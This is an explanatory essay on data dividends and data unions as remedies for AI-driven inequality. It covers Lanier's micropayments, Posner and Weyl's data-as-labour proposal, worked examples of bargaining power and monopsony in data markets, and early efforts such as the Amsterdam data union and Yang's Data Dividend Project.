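# Data dividends as a response to economic inequality from computing and AI

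## What a data dividend is and why inequality is the argument for it

A data dividend is a payment to people, individually or as a group, out of what firms earn from systems that depend on their data. These systems include search engines, recommendation feeds and large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, which learn from much of what people have put on the internet. The term has no settled definition. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea as giving users a share of the profits from a technology that their data helped train. It distinguishes this from crowdwork, in which a firm pays people a small sum for each image they label or sentence they check. Unlike crowdwork, a dividend can also pay for the data people produce while doing something else, such as watching films or clicking links, and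 for data that firms collected years ago.

The idea of very small payments over a network is older than the web. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, an early theorist of hypertext, imagined two-way links that would let readers pay for whatever they opened. According to the survey *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017), a first wave of working systems, including NetBill, PayWord and MicroMint, appeared in the mid-1990s, and most of them failed. Dial-up connections were slow (a system called CyberCash took 15 to 20 seconds to complete a payment), few merchants signed up, and users had to keep deciding whether an item was worth a few cents. All of these schemes sent money from readers to publishers. In *Markets and Privacy*, Laudon (1993) proposed paying the people whom the data describe. He wanted a national market to be the only legal channel for reselling personal information, with part of each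 sale going into the account of the person concerned. He aimed to protect privacy, reasoning that firms would pry less if they had to pay for it. He expected prices to be too low to attract many sellers.

Inequality became the main argument with *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), a book by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In an interview with Been (2013), *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments*, he gave the example of a translator whose phrases are used in an automatic translation program. She would collect a tiny royalty whenever the program drew on them, and a lifetime of such royalties would add up to wealth as well as income. In 2018 the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argued that producing data is labor and proposed data unions to bargain over its price. Politicians soon took up the idea. In his February 2019 State of the State speech,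 California governor Gavin Newsom said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). The California Data Dividends Working Group, an unofficial group of scholars and practitioners, then tried to turn his statement into a policy in its *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020).

### The argument from inequality

Advocates of data dividends argue that automation and market concentration move income from workers to the owners of firms. They say the systems that do this need data, which come from the same people who lose income, so those people should receive a share of the gains.

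The best evidence for the opening premise concerns automation and wages. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative wages of groups who specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates that automation accounts for 52% of the rise since 1980 in inequality between groups of workers.

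About a fifth of that 52% comes from automating jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent, and employers gain most by automating the jobs that carry one. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $10. Society as a whole is $5 worse off, since it spends $25 on machinery to free labour worth $20. The owner's gain comes out of the worker's pay. The same mechanism narrows the pay gaps within the affected groups, because the best-paid jobs are the ones automated.

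Advocates usually claim more from these results than they show. The results measure gaps between groups of workers, not the split of income between wages and profits, so they do not show a transfer from workers as a class to owners as a class. The 2025 estimate also uses US data from 1980 to 2016, before companies had released any large language model to the public. Applying it to present-day AI is an extrapolation, and the effect could go either way. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, points out that firms can use AI to replace workers or to make them more productive, and that the effect on wages depends on which they choose. In the working-paper version of their first study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found that large changes in wage inequality can accompany modest gains in productivity.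 This makes it harder to pay a dividend out of the gains, because the harm may be large in places where there is little new wealth to share.

Market concentration has weaker support as a cause of wage gaps. In the same 2021 paper, the two economists found that rising market power, higher markups and the decline of unions did not play a major role in US wage inequality. The Working Group nevertheless treats concentration as central. It argues that a platform with more data can offer better services, which bring in more users and more data, until its profits reflect market power more than any value it adds. Kasy reaches a similar conclusion from scaling laws, the empirical rules for how a model's error falls as data, model size and computing grow. Since performance improves with scale, a firm that wants to lead must buy enormous quantities of data and computing, and universities and other non-commercial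 bodies cannot keep up. Both accounts can be true, because concentration could make shareholders much richer without changing the pay gap between machinists and accountants. Evidence for that effect would have to come from profits and share ownership rather than studies of wages.

The premise about data is loosely true, since almost everyone online has contributed something, but the people who lose out are not necessarily the ones who contributed. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argued in a review of Lanier's book that a cab driver who loses his living to self-driving cars did not help to make their maps, so it is hard to see why he should get a royalty. When Been put this to him, Lanier answered that streets keep changing and that whoever reports a new pothole will have something valuable to sell. He said the cabbies would have to be doing other things, which leaves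 the driver with nothing. Lanier's case has since become slightly stronger, because firms such as Tesla have collected billions of hours of driving footage. Ordinary drivers therefore do help to train these systems, though it is a matter of luck whether a displaced cab driver is among them.

People can also be harmed by data that others share. Kasy imagines a health insurer that uses volunteers' records to learn how to predict a disease from publicly visible traits. It then refuses cover to everyone likely to have the disease, including people who kept their records private. Economists call this effect of one person's data on others a data externality. It arises because the data also reveal things about similar people. A scheme that pays the volunteers would not compensate the others who are refused cover.

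An AI company needs electricity as much as it needs data, yet it pays the power company the going rate and owes it no share of the profits. Advocates of a data dividend therefore have to explain why data are different. They offer three explanations, which justify quite different payments but often appear in the same document. The Working Group uses all three.

### Three grounds for a payment

One argument for paying people is that they contributed something useful and should receive what it was worth. Lanier's translator is a clear example. Under this argument, payments would differ from person to person, cover past contributions, and exclude anyone whose data no system used. The size of each payment depends on whether "worth" means average value, which is the dataset's total value divided by the number of contributors, or marginal value, which is the value lost if one contributor leaves.

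An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Let a model be worth $1 million times the base-10 logarithm of its number of contributors, n:

V(n) = $1,000,000 × log₁₀(n)

With 1,000,000 contributors, the model is worth $6 million, or an average of $6 per contributor. If one person withdraws, the value falls by about $0.43, which is $1,000,000 / (n × ln 10) for n contributors. A firm that paid everyone this marginal value would pay out about $434,000, or about 7% of the model's value, and keep the rest. With ten million contributors, the model is worth $7 million and the marginal value drops to about four cents, so the total payout is still about $434,000 but makes up only 6% of the model's value.

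The logarithm is a convenience, but real models also gain less from each additional piece of data. Kasy cites a scaling law from researchers at Google DeepMind in which the part of the error that depends on data falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. Each doubling of the data therefore removes about 18% of what remains of that part. A firm could add that $0.43 is an ordinary price, because a shop in a competitive market pays its assistants roughly what one more assistant would add to sales. By that standard, nobody is cheating the contributors.

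The reply to the firm is that people get $0.43 when each of them bargains alone. If 900,000 of the million contributors threatened to leave together, the model would stand to fall in value from $6 million to $5 million, so the group could ask for up to $1 million, or $1.11 each. If 999,000 acted together, the loss would be $3 million, and each could ask for about $3. The data are the same in every case, and only the number of people able to withhold them together changes. This is the bargaining ground for a dividend. The market for data is close to a monopsony, in which one or a few buyers can hold the price down, and a dividend makes up the difference between what people receive and what they would get on equal terms. The Working Group similarly speaks of recovering "unpaid wages" for collective labour. The argument does not produce a single figure, and in this example the amount could be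 anything from $0.43 to nearly $6 each.

Existing deals for training data fit this picture fairly well. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 24 major deals made between 2020 and 2025 and found that only 7 paid the people who had created the material. In the other 17, an intermediary kept the money. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, for instance, and the users who wrote the posts receive none of it. The researchers attribute this to scale, since a single writer is too small for an AI company to negotiate with. The journalists of *Le Monde*, who had a union, did secure 25% of the revenue from their paper's deal, which is consistent with this explanation. The sample includes only publicly reported deals, so it should be treated with caution.

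If the problem is unequal bargaining power, though, money is only one possible remedy and perhaps not the best. Kasy observes that users of a social network put up with data collection because their friends are there and nobody can organise everyone to leave together. He compares this with telephones, where customers of rival companies can call each other and so can switch freely. Making platforms connect in the same way would give users more bargaining power without paying them. Paying for data without correcting the imbalance could even do harm, and the Working Group fears a market in which poor people sell their privacy to make ends meet.

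The third explanation does not require measurement. Alaska pays its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on the state's oil income. *A citizen's income and wealth fund for the UK*, a study by the British think tank IPPR, quotes former advisers to Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the dividend. They recalled that he wanted Alaskans to share the returns equally because they owned the wealth together in equal parts, not as charity or levelling. In April 2018 Chris Hughes, who had made his fortune as an early partner in Facebook, proposed a similar fund for data, which he called "the common wealth", according to Quartz (2018). The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied the Alaskan fund, told the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice that the comparison is difficult because oil belongs equally to all Alaskans, whereas people will ask whether their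 data is worth more than their neighbour's.

Someone who takes the common-inheritance view can reply that nobody's individual part matters if a model's value comes from a data commons, the pool of writing, images, code and behaviour records that many people made and no one owns as a whole. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) takes this position and treats the millions of people who built the commons as the true source of most of the models' value. AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while those people currently receive an amount in the low billions, most of it from a single settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors.

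Under the inheritance argument, everyone receives the same payment, including the cab driver. In the invented example, the payment could be at most the average value of $6, and in practice it would be a fraction of that because engineers and computers also helped make the model. The idea of an inheritance doesn't determine the fraction, so that is a political decision. One objection is the companies' defence, which *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* also records, that their models give back to the commons by producing new material, including mathematical results. One could compare these companies to fertiliser companies that sell a useful product. It is also unclear which community should receive the money. Alaska's oil lies under Alaska, but the text used to train a language model comes from all over the world, and it is not obvious why Californians should collect on behalf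 of Brazilian or Indonesian writers. Finally, if citizenship entitles people to the money, an ordinary tax on profits would serve just as well. The use of data would then be a reason to tax these firms in particular, but would have no bearing on who receives the proceeds.

### How much inequality a payment could remove

Whether a data dividend would make a society more equal depends on its size and how many people receive it. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everyone receives the same income, to 100, where one person receives everything. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the mean income and multiplied by 100. Vincent and colleagues give 2016 figures of 39.1 for the United States and 25.9 for Finland, the lowest among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The incomes of two randomly chosen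 Americans therefore differed on average by 78% of the mean income, and those of two Finns by 52%.

Suppose a government funds a dividend by taking the same percentage of everyone's income, then pays the money out in equal amounts. Average income stays the same, every gap shrinks by that percentage, and so does the index. A levy of 1% would lower the American figure from 39.1 to 38.7, and reaching the Finnish figure would take a levy of about 34%. A levy on company profits would reduce inequality more per dollar, because shareholders tend to be richer than average, but it would still have to be large. The model in the invented example would bring each contributor between $0.43 and $6. Payments that small may be fair, but they would not noticeably change the distribution of income.

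The Gini index can also measure how unequally the dividend itself is distributed. A dividend that goes mostly to a few people has a high Gini index, but as Vincent and colleagues acknowledge, it could still reduce inequality in the country as a whole if those people are poor.

### Six design questions

Vincent and colleagues listed the choices that anyone who wants to pay a data dividend has to make. The cases in the following sections differ in those choices.

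- Funding: who pays, and on what basis. A government could tax the revenue that AI brings in, charge firms for each unit of data they use, or tax a defined class of technology companies. One proposal from 2018 would have taken half of all estimated revenue from data.
- Implementer: who runs the scheme. It could be a state, the companies themselves, or a body like a trade union. A state may have no access to a company's models and datasets.
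- Tasks: which systems count. This also settles whose data count. Where one person can supply many records, as with product reviews, a small group tends to supply most of them.
- Time period: whether the payment covers data that people have already given, data still to come, or both. Only payments for future data can encourage people to produce more.
- Form of payment, which Vincent and colleagues call disbursement. At one end every contributor gets a personal cheque, and at the other the money goes into a common pot for schools or roads.
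- Valuation: how to divide the money. A scheme can pay by the measured effect of each record on a model, a fixed sum per record, or a fixed sum per person.

In designing a data dividend, one choice often rules out others. A state without access to the models cannot pay people according to the measured effect of their data. If the money goes to schools, nobody has to value individual records. Funding is separate from the other choices because it determines how much money there is, not how to split it. The valuation rule can determine whether a scheme reduces or increases inequality. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, some rules produced nearly equal dividends and others produced dividends far more unequal than American incomes.

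## Data as labor: Posner and Weyl's data unions

Posner and Weyl propose data unions in the fifth chapter of *Radical Markets* (2018). They argue that people who use Facebook or Google are doing unpaid work for those firms and should organise as factory workers once did. A state that designs a data dividend has to decide who pays, who qualifies and how much each person's records are worth, but a data union would leave these questions to bargaining. Firms would pay whatever their users were strong enough to demand, without a tax. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), a five-page paper by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues including Lanier and Weyl, gave the economic argument.

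### Capital or labour

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues describe two ways of looking at data. The prevailing view, which they call data as capital, treats data as a by-product of people enjoying themselves online. On this view, whoever collects the data owns them and keeps the profit, which encourages entrepreneurs. People whose jobs AI takes over can live on a basic income or move into work that machines do badly. Under data as labor, the people who produce the data own them and receive the proceeds, which encourages them to supply more and better data. Producing data then becomes a kind of job, with some of the standing that a job brings.

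Posner and Weyl claim that in a competitive market the users' share of the value would be more than negligible, though they do not claim that users create all of it. Computing power, programmers, entrepreneurs and the appeal of a large network also contribute, and firms must build the systems that record users' clicks.

Posner and Weyl worry about inequality because the big technology firms pay out so little of their income in wages. They put labour's share of income at those firms at 5 to 15 percent, against 80 percent at Walmart, according to Porter's 2018 New York Times column, *Shouldn't you be paid for your data?* If the rest of the economy came to resemble these firms, Posner and Weyl warn, labour's share of all income could fall from about 70 percent to between 20 and 30. This concerns the split between wages and profits, not the pay gaps between groups of workers that Acemoglu and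 Restrepo traced to automation. Such a fall would require AI firms to make up most of the economy, though. If they paid 10 percent of their income to labour and all other firms paid 70, they would have to make up three-quarters of the economy to bring the average down to 25 percent. At a tenth of the economy, they would lower it to 64.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues add that free data makes AI worse. Firms learn much more about what people consume, because consuming leaves a trail, than about how people do their jobs. Workers expect pay for that kind of knowledge, and their employers do not give internal records away. AI firms therefore pay strangers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label material they may know little about. They also collect answers from people who are there for another reason, such as learning a language on Duolingo or proving they are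 human on a reCAPTCHA test. A good translator who spots a mistake in a machine translation has no particular reason to correct it. This argument is convincing for data that takes skill to produce. It is much less convincing for the trail people leave as they click, because paying them would not make that data better.

### Why the price is close to zero

Most of the blame, on this account, belongs to monopsony. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, add that a monopsonist buys less as well as paying less. A large employer that raises pay to attract one more worker usually has to raise it for everyone it already employs, so it stops short of what the extra worker is worth. The standard formula for how far short uses the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which supply rises when pay rises by 1 percent:

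pay = (value of the last unit) × e / (1 + e)

At an elasticity of 1, workers get half of what the last unit is worth. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues report that economists who randomly varied the pay for tasks on Mechanical Turk found elasticities well below 1. Their own estimates were even smaller for active users of a Microsoft programme that gives loyalty points for searching with Bing. At a hypothetical elasticity of 0.1, the firm would profit most by paying about 9 cents for a dollar's worth of data.

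The Bing estimate supports Posner and Weyl's claim that firms can underpay for data much better than it supports their claim that proper pay would make AI more productive. People who hardly search more when the points go up would hardly produce more data if they were paid fairly. At an elasticity of 0.1, raising pay elevenfold, from 9 cents to the full dollar, brings in only about 27 percent more searches. The estimate was also unfinished work when Posner and Weyl cited it.

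Monopsony explains why companies would pay little for users' data, but explaining why they pay nothing also requires some history. Early web companies sought users without much idea of how to make money from them, and a movement for free software taught people to expect free services. Google and then Facebook turned to advertising targeted using users' data. People got used to this exchange, and few knew that their data were also useful for training AI. The firms that benefit, which Lanier calls "siren servers", have no reason to tell them.

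Knowing about it might not help much, however. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Too Much Data* that prices can be low even when people are not ignorant, because of the data externality. People whom a platform already knows through others' data have less left to protect, so they will sell their own for less. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data?* illustrates this with two users whose characteristics are closely correlated.

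Suppose two people each value their privacy at $10, and the platform would earn $7 from knowing everything about either of them. At those values neither should sell. But if the correlation between them is 0.9, data about one reveal 81 percent (0.9 squared) of what there is to know about the other. If the platform pays the first person $10, the second has only $1.90 worth of privacy left and will sell for anything above that. The platform then pays about $11.90 for data worth $14 to it. The first person breaks even, the second loses about $8, and the three of them together are $6 worse off than if nobody had traded. The first person may not get $10 either. If he expects the second to sell, he also has only $1.90 worth of privacy left to protect, and both will settle for that. As the correlation approaches 1, the price approaches zero.

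Acemoglu and colleagues find that closing the data market would, under some conditions, leave people better off. Competition between platforms does not fix the low prices and may make things worse, which counts against the common hope that more rivals to Big Tech would mean a fairer deal. The researchers propose passing the data through a mediator.

In the example of the $6 million model, a contributor could ask for only 43 cents because the model would have been almost as good without her data. Here the price is low for a different reason, which is that the seller is willing to accept little. Both problems can occur at once, and people can overcome them only by acting together. The two people in the current example would refuse any joint offer below $20, and since the platform gains only $14, it would not get the data. A union that served its members well would therefore sometimes turn money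 down, which is a limitation if its purpose is to provide an income.

Other economists have worried about the opposite problem, that firms share too little data. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti note that many firms can use the same record at once, so society gains when useful records circulate. But a firm that owns data may hoard them for fear that a rival will use them to overtake it. Jones and Tonetti conclude that people should own the data about themselves. People would weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many buyers, and the result would be close to the best possible. In their model, though, a person's privacy suffers only when her own data are used. When one person's data also reveal information about others, individual owners sell too cheaply, and ownership alone does not protect them. A union could address both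 problems, because it could share the same data with many companies, as Posner and Weyl expect it might, or withhold them from all.

### The union and the strike

Posner and Weyl imagine a union that recruits members by promising them more for their data. Once it has enough members, it threatens Facebook or Google with a strike. In the simplest kind of strike, members stay off the service for a day. In a more elaborate kind, members would reach their Facebook accounts through the union's own platform, so the union could shut the accounts or limit their use during a strike. Posner and Weyl note that an internet provider could already do this technically, though it would have to set itself up as a labour union to avoid antitrust charges. In *Should Facebook users organize a “union”?*, a post on his site, Posner gives the example of a cat video, which the union would forward to Facebook in normal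 times and hold back during a dispute.

Such a strike would deprive Facebook of data it could use for machine learning and, because the strikers are also its audience, of advertising revenue. Posner and Weyl compare this to car workers who could refuse to buy cars as well as to build them. The union could also enforce its picket line electronically, whereas a traditional union has to rely on solidarity. Because of network effects, people would have less reason to use Facebook on a day when their friends had all stayed away.

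How much a union could ask for depends on how many contributors it covers. The figures below are for the example model, which has a million contributors and is worth $1 million times the base-10 logarithm of the number of contributors.

| Contributors in the union | Value the firm loses if they all leave | Loss per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $46,000 | $0.46 |
| 50% | $301,000 | $0.60 |
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $1.11 |
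| 99% | $2,000,000 | $2.02 |

A union of half the contributors, which would be very hard to organise, could ask for only 17 cents more per member than each could ask for alone. Almost all the leverage comes once the union includes most contributors and the firm has few other people to turn to. These figures are also upper limits, since a firm that stands to lose $2.02 per member will try to settle for less.

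The same arithmetic shows why Posner and Weyl want the union to control the accounts. With 99 percent of contributors on strike, 10,000 remain, and one more would add about $43 to the value of the model. The firm could therefore offer strikebreakers twenty times what the union was demanding for them and still profit. The more members join a strike, the more each can earn by breaking it. Social pressure might hold a group of friends to a one-day Facebook strike, but it would be less effective among a million strangers whose writing had ended up in a training set.

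Stored data would also weaken a data strike. An ordinary strike works because a car company cannot sell last year's labour again, but a company that has already collected ten years of posts loses only the new ones when members walk out, and it keeps the models it has trained. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which helps, but a strike would have little effect on a model already in use unless the firm also had to stop using what it had learned from the erased data.

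In 2019, Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated data strikes on a real dataset for a recommender system. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2026), a wiki entry written by a language model and named after the 2018 paper, reports their results. A strike by about 30 percent of users removed roughly half of the benefit of personalisation on a dataset of moderate size, but strikes became less effective as datasets grew. In the invented example, a 30 percent strike removes under 3 percent of the model's value. Much of the difference arises because the simulation measured the loss against the improvement that personal data bring, while the example measures it against the model's entire value. Still, strikes weaken with size in both, which favours the largest firms, the ones a union would most want to confront. In the example, having ten million contributors instead of one million would cut the half-strength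 union's claim from 60 cents a member to 6.

Besides handling payment, Posner and Weyl's data union would vouch for the quality of members' work and help them build careers, as industrial unions used to do. Paying for data would require some check on quality, since a flat rate per post would reward people for posting rubbish. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues wanted to base pay on how much each data point improves a model's predictions. That requires access to the model, which a union would have to win by bargaining.

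Later in 2018, Lanier and Weyl renamed the intermediary a "mediator of individual data," or MID. *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, a summary by the consultancy Xische, describes MIDs as bigger than an individual and smaller than a nation. They would handle requests for data and collect the payments, with some paying members immediately and others once a year. Members could choose among several mediators, whereas the original sketch had a single union dealing with the platform. A later Noema essay, *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, imagines similar bodies called data coalitions. The law would put them under their members' control, and members could vote or leave. A person who joined one coalition over another might lose access to particular services.

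The economist Joshua Gans, in *Paying for Data* (Digitopoly, 2019), asked whether such mediators would just be more technology companies or whether the state would create and regulate them, as it does banks. Dividing contributors among several mediators would also weaken their bargaining position. Ten mediators, each with a tenth of the contributors, could ask for 46 cents per member if they bargained separately and nearly $6 if they went on strike together, but competition law usually forbids sellers from agreeing on a price.

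In his review essay *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*, Levine (2020) judged most of the book's proposals too poorly worked out to count as a serious plan of action. On the data union, he objected to the gap between the union's threat and its means of carrying it out. Posner and Weyl had written that the technical details would be complex but that one could imagine a range of approaches, and Levine answered "If only." That seems a fair verdict on the 2018 text, which does not explain how a union would reach 90 percent of anything. Dutch users did found a data union in 2018.

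### What a household might earn

The idea became famous through an estimate that a household of four could receive $20,000 a year for its data. According to Porter, the estimate assumes that AI accounts for 10 percent of the economy and that AI companies pay two-thirds of their income for data, the same share that labour gets in the economy as a whole. American output in 2018 was about $20.5 trillion and the population about 327 million. These assumptions therefore imply about $4,200 a person, or $16,700 for four, so the estimate is a little high but roughly the right size.

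The two-thirds share is the doubtful part. In an ordinary company that share pays all the employees, but here it would all go to users, leaving a third for engineers, data centres and shareholders. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues defend a large share by arguing that returns to data may fall only slowly, or even rise, because the most valuable tasks are impossible without a great deal of data. If a model's value grows as the number of contributors raised to some power a, then paying contributors their marginal value gives them exactly the fraction a of the total value. If a is above 1, the payments add up to more than the firm earns, so it could not make them. A two-thirds share therefore implies that doubling the data raises the value by 59 percent. In the logarithmic example, doubling the data raises the value by 5 percent, and contributors paid their marginal value receive 7 percent of the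 total. At that rate the household of four would get about $1,750. Scaling laws do not settle the matter, because they describe a model's error and nobody has a reliable rule for converting error into dollars.

Other numbers are harder to defend. Weyl told reporters that data should be worth about $1,000 a year per social media user, according to BigDATAwire's *Momentum Builds for a 'Data Labor Movement'* (2018). Facebook's average revenue per user in the United States and Canada was then about $112, according to Tech Liberation's *How do you value data?* (2019), a post on a blog that opposes regulation of technology. Even if Facebook had paid out all of that revenue, a family of four would have received less than $450, or about 2 percent of $20,000. The comparison is only partly fair because Posner and Weyl were describing a future economy with far more AI, but it shows how little there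 was to share at the time.

The same post lists prices that data have sold for. American motor vehicle departments sold some records for a cent each, and a Dutch student who auctioned all his personal data raised €350. One reason for such low prices is that data are often valuable inside one relationship and nearly worthless outside it. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went through bankruptcy, its loyalty programme was its most valuable asset, at nearly $1 billion, yet the official who examined it doubted that another company could make much use of it. A data union's threat to sell elsewhere would therefore often not be credible, and the union would have to rely on withholding data.

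If people did receive the money, it would reduce inequality considerably. The payments would total two-thirds of a tenth of national income, or 6.7 percent. Funded by an equal percentage levy on all incomes and paid out equally, they would lower the American Gini index from 39.1 to about 36.5, and they would lower it further if the money came out of profits. But in the economy that Posner and Weyl describe, the shift to AI firms would already have taken about 6 points of national income away from labour, so the data wage would be roughly as large as the loss it was meant to repair.

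### Whether free services are already the wage

By some measures, users get a great deal for their data. Tech Liberation takes an estimate of 20 hours a month on Facebook, values each hour at the average wage of $28 and arrives at about $6,700 a year. That is sixty times what Facebook earned from a North American user, which would mean users gain more from the exchange than Facebook does. The method is crude because it values those hours at what people would have earned by working, and most of them could not have worked extra hours at the average wage whenever they liked. It also leaves out what they would have enjoyed doing instead.

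Even a good estimate would not settle the argument, since buyers often value things at more than they pay for them. A baker's customers may value a loaf at far more than its price, but the baker still has to pay for flour. Lanier and Balwit (2020), in *Data Dignity*, object that the present barter, financed by advertising, has produced poor-quality results. Part of the trouble is that everyone gets the same service. Someone who writes careful reviews gets the same search engine as someone who contributes nothing, so the barter gives people no reason to supply good data.

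Gans raised a more technical objection in Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018). Suppose a service is worth $10 to a user, who gives up $2 worth of privacy to use it. A monopolist will charge $8. If a law then makes the monopolist pay her $3 for her data, the firm can raise the price to $11, and she is no better off. If she can also choose how much data to supply, the result is worse, because the payment tempts her to supply more than she wants to and she still gains nothing overall. The law makes a difference when the service is free and funded by advertisers. A compulsory payment then acts like a minimum wage, so users receive more and the firm uses less of their data. Some users would lose by that, because they like what the service does with their data. Lanier and Weyl had raised the possibility of a "minimum data wage" but left open how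 it would work for something people enjoy.

Gans's model is a good reason to doubt a legal price for data, but it is less relevant to a union. In the model, the monopolist makes an offer and each user either accepts it or goes without the service, so the monopolist can always take back whatever the law gives users. A union would bargain over the price of the service and the payment for data together, and it could withdraw both the customers and their data. The division of the $8 surplus would then depend on which side could hold out longer in a strike. The model does imply that a union would gain nothing by bargaining over data alone, because the firm could start charging for the service.

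Opponents of paying people for data point to surveys suggesting that people put a low price on their privacy. Economists cited by Tech Liberation used smartphone apps that collected different data, and found that the average person would make a one-time payment of $1.19 to hide their location and $4.05 to hide their contact list. The results from *Too Much Data* make such figures hard to interpret. Someone whose friends have already uploaded their address books gains little by hiding hers, so she would rationally pay little to do it, however much she minded the exposure.

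### Whether browsing is work

Many people's first reaction to treating data as labor is that scrolling through photographs is not a job. The philosopher Julian David Jonker takes this objection seriously but argues that it does not settle the matter. In everyday thinking, he says, work has a claim to priority over other things and takes effort that deserves recognition. He compares an investment analyst who relaxes with a video game to a professional player practising the same manoeuvre. When dinner is ready, the professional has an excuse for staying at the screen, even if the family resents it, and the analyst does not. Most data production fails this standard. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for her university, but hardly anyone would say she is also working for the search company.

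Jonker's second way of deciding what counts as labour looks at why the law protects workers. He finds three reasons. Nearly everyone has to sell their labour because they need a steady income. An employer can usually manage without any one worker more easily than the worker can manage without the job. And an employment contract is open-ended, so the employer can direct the worker in ways nobody wrote down, which invites abuse. He finds the same conditions with data. Nearly everyone online gives data away, a platform loses almost nothing when one user leaves, and the terms of service let it reuse the data for purposes nobody foresaw. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, for example, data that Facebook users had given for academic research was used to profile voters for the 2016 Trump campaign. Because users are vulnerable in the same ways as workers, he concludes, the law should treat data like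 labour in some respects and make room for data unions and data strikes. He thinks breaking up the big platforms would not be enough, because a single user is dispensable to a small platform too.

The middle step is sound, and the coverage figures support it. The other two fit less well. People sell their labour because they need the money, but they give data away because they want the service. Users who strike lose a day of Facebook rather than a day's food, so a data strike is easier to sustain than a miners' strike, and protecting the strikers is less urgent. The open-endedness also differs, because an employer can tell a worker what to do all day, while a platform that reuses old records takes up none of its users' time.

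The argument may also apply too broadly. Electricity companies, banks and airlines can do without any one customer, and they set terms that customers cannot change. Societies have mostly responded with consumer protection and price regulation, without treating customers as workers. Jonker's comparison shows that users need some way to act together or some legal protection, but not that the protection must come from labour law or include a payment. The abuses he lists mostly concern surveillance, leaks and the appropriation of people's writing.

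He considers only records of online behaviour, where the everyday objection is strongest. Language models, however, learn largely from text that people wrote deliberately. A programmer who spends an hour answering a stranger's question on a forum has done what other programmers would recognise as skilled work, even if nobody paid her. If any contribution to the data economy counts as labour, hers does, and her union would resemble the journalists' union that won a quarter of the revenue from *Le Monde*'s deal more than an association of Facebook users.

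In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, Weyl (2020) says his chapter with Posner focused too much on pay and neglected who controls privacy, attention and the quality of information. He also thinks they missed the best argument for data unions, which is that most data are social and so no individual can meaningfully own them. This fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found, but it also makes data unions harder to run in practice. If a member quits in protest, some of her data are not hers alone to withdraw, such as a photograph of her cousin's wedding or an address book that lists her friends.

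## What data unions and public pilots have paid

Posner and Weyl's *Radical Markets* inspired a data union within months of its publication. On 29 June 2018, about 50 people met in Amsterdam to plan what they called the first data labor union. Reinier Tromp led it with Paul Tang, a Dutch Labour member of the European Parliament who had taken the idea from the book. The union had 1,300 members, according to Netkwesties' *Letting Facebook and Google pay for data as labor*, and Tang and Tromp hoped for millions.

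Tang did not think the union needed to be very big. He expected Facebook and Google to talk to it to avoid trouble, as employers do with unions. He also argued that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, was too weak because it gives rights only to individuals. The union's immediate plans were to teach people that their data had value, give members a toolkit for protecting their privacy, and sue firms that broke the GDPR. In August 2018 its leaders were still debating what to demand, though Tang mentioned estimates of $20 to $200 for each Facebook member's data.

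Arjen Lubach, a Dutch television host, had already tried something like a strike by urging his viewers to leave Facebook, a campaign that Netkwesties calls a failure. The union was also too small for a strike to give it much bargaining power. In the invented example of a model with a million contributors, a walkout by 1,300 of them would cost the firm about $565, or 43 cents each, the same amount one person could ask for alone. Facebook had more than two billion users, so 1,300 people would have been a much smaller share.

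Andrew Yang, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, launched the Data Dividend Project in June 2020, relying on a legal right instead of a strike. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since that January, lets Californians see the data a business holds about them, forbid its sale, and have it deleted. They can also appoint an "authorized agent" to use these rights for them. Yang's *Make tech companies pay you for your data* (2020) proposed that hundreds of thousands of people appoint the project as their agent, so that firms would have to pay its members or risk losing the data. The project's target was one million sign-ups, according to IAPP's *Yang launches Data Dividend Project*.

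The threat to a firm depended on its business. An order to stop selling data hurts a data broker, but it does less harm to Facebook and Google, which mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach particular people. Deletion would hurt them more, but a member who kept using the service would start building a new record the next day.

Members linked their PayPal accounts so that they could "theoretically" receive money (AdExchanger, 2020). Yang suggested $20, $50 or $100 a year, according to TechNadu's *Andrew Yang Proposes the Introduction of “Data Dividends” in the United States*, and spoke of hundreds of dollars to ABC7 News. He later cited in court a figure of $76 billion for what companies earned in 2018 from collecting Americans' data online, or about $230 a person. A payment of $100 would have taken over 40 percent of that, and "hundreds" would have taken nearly all of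 it.

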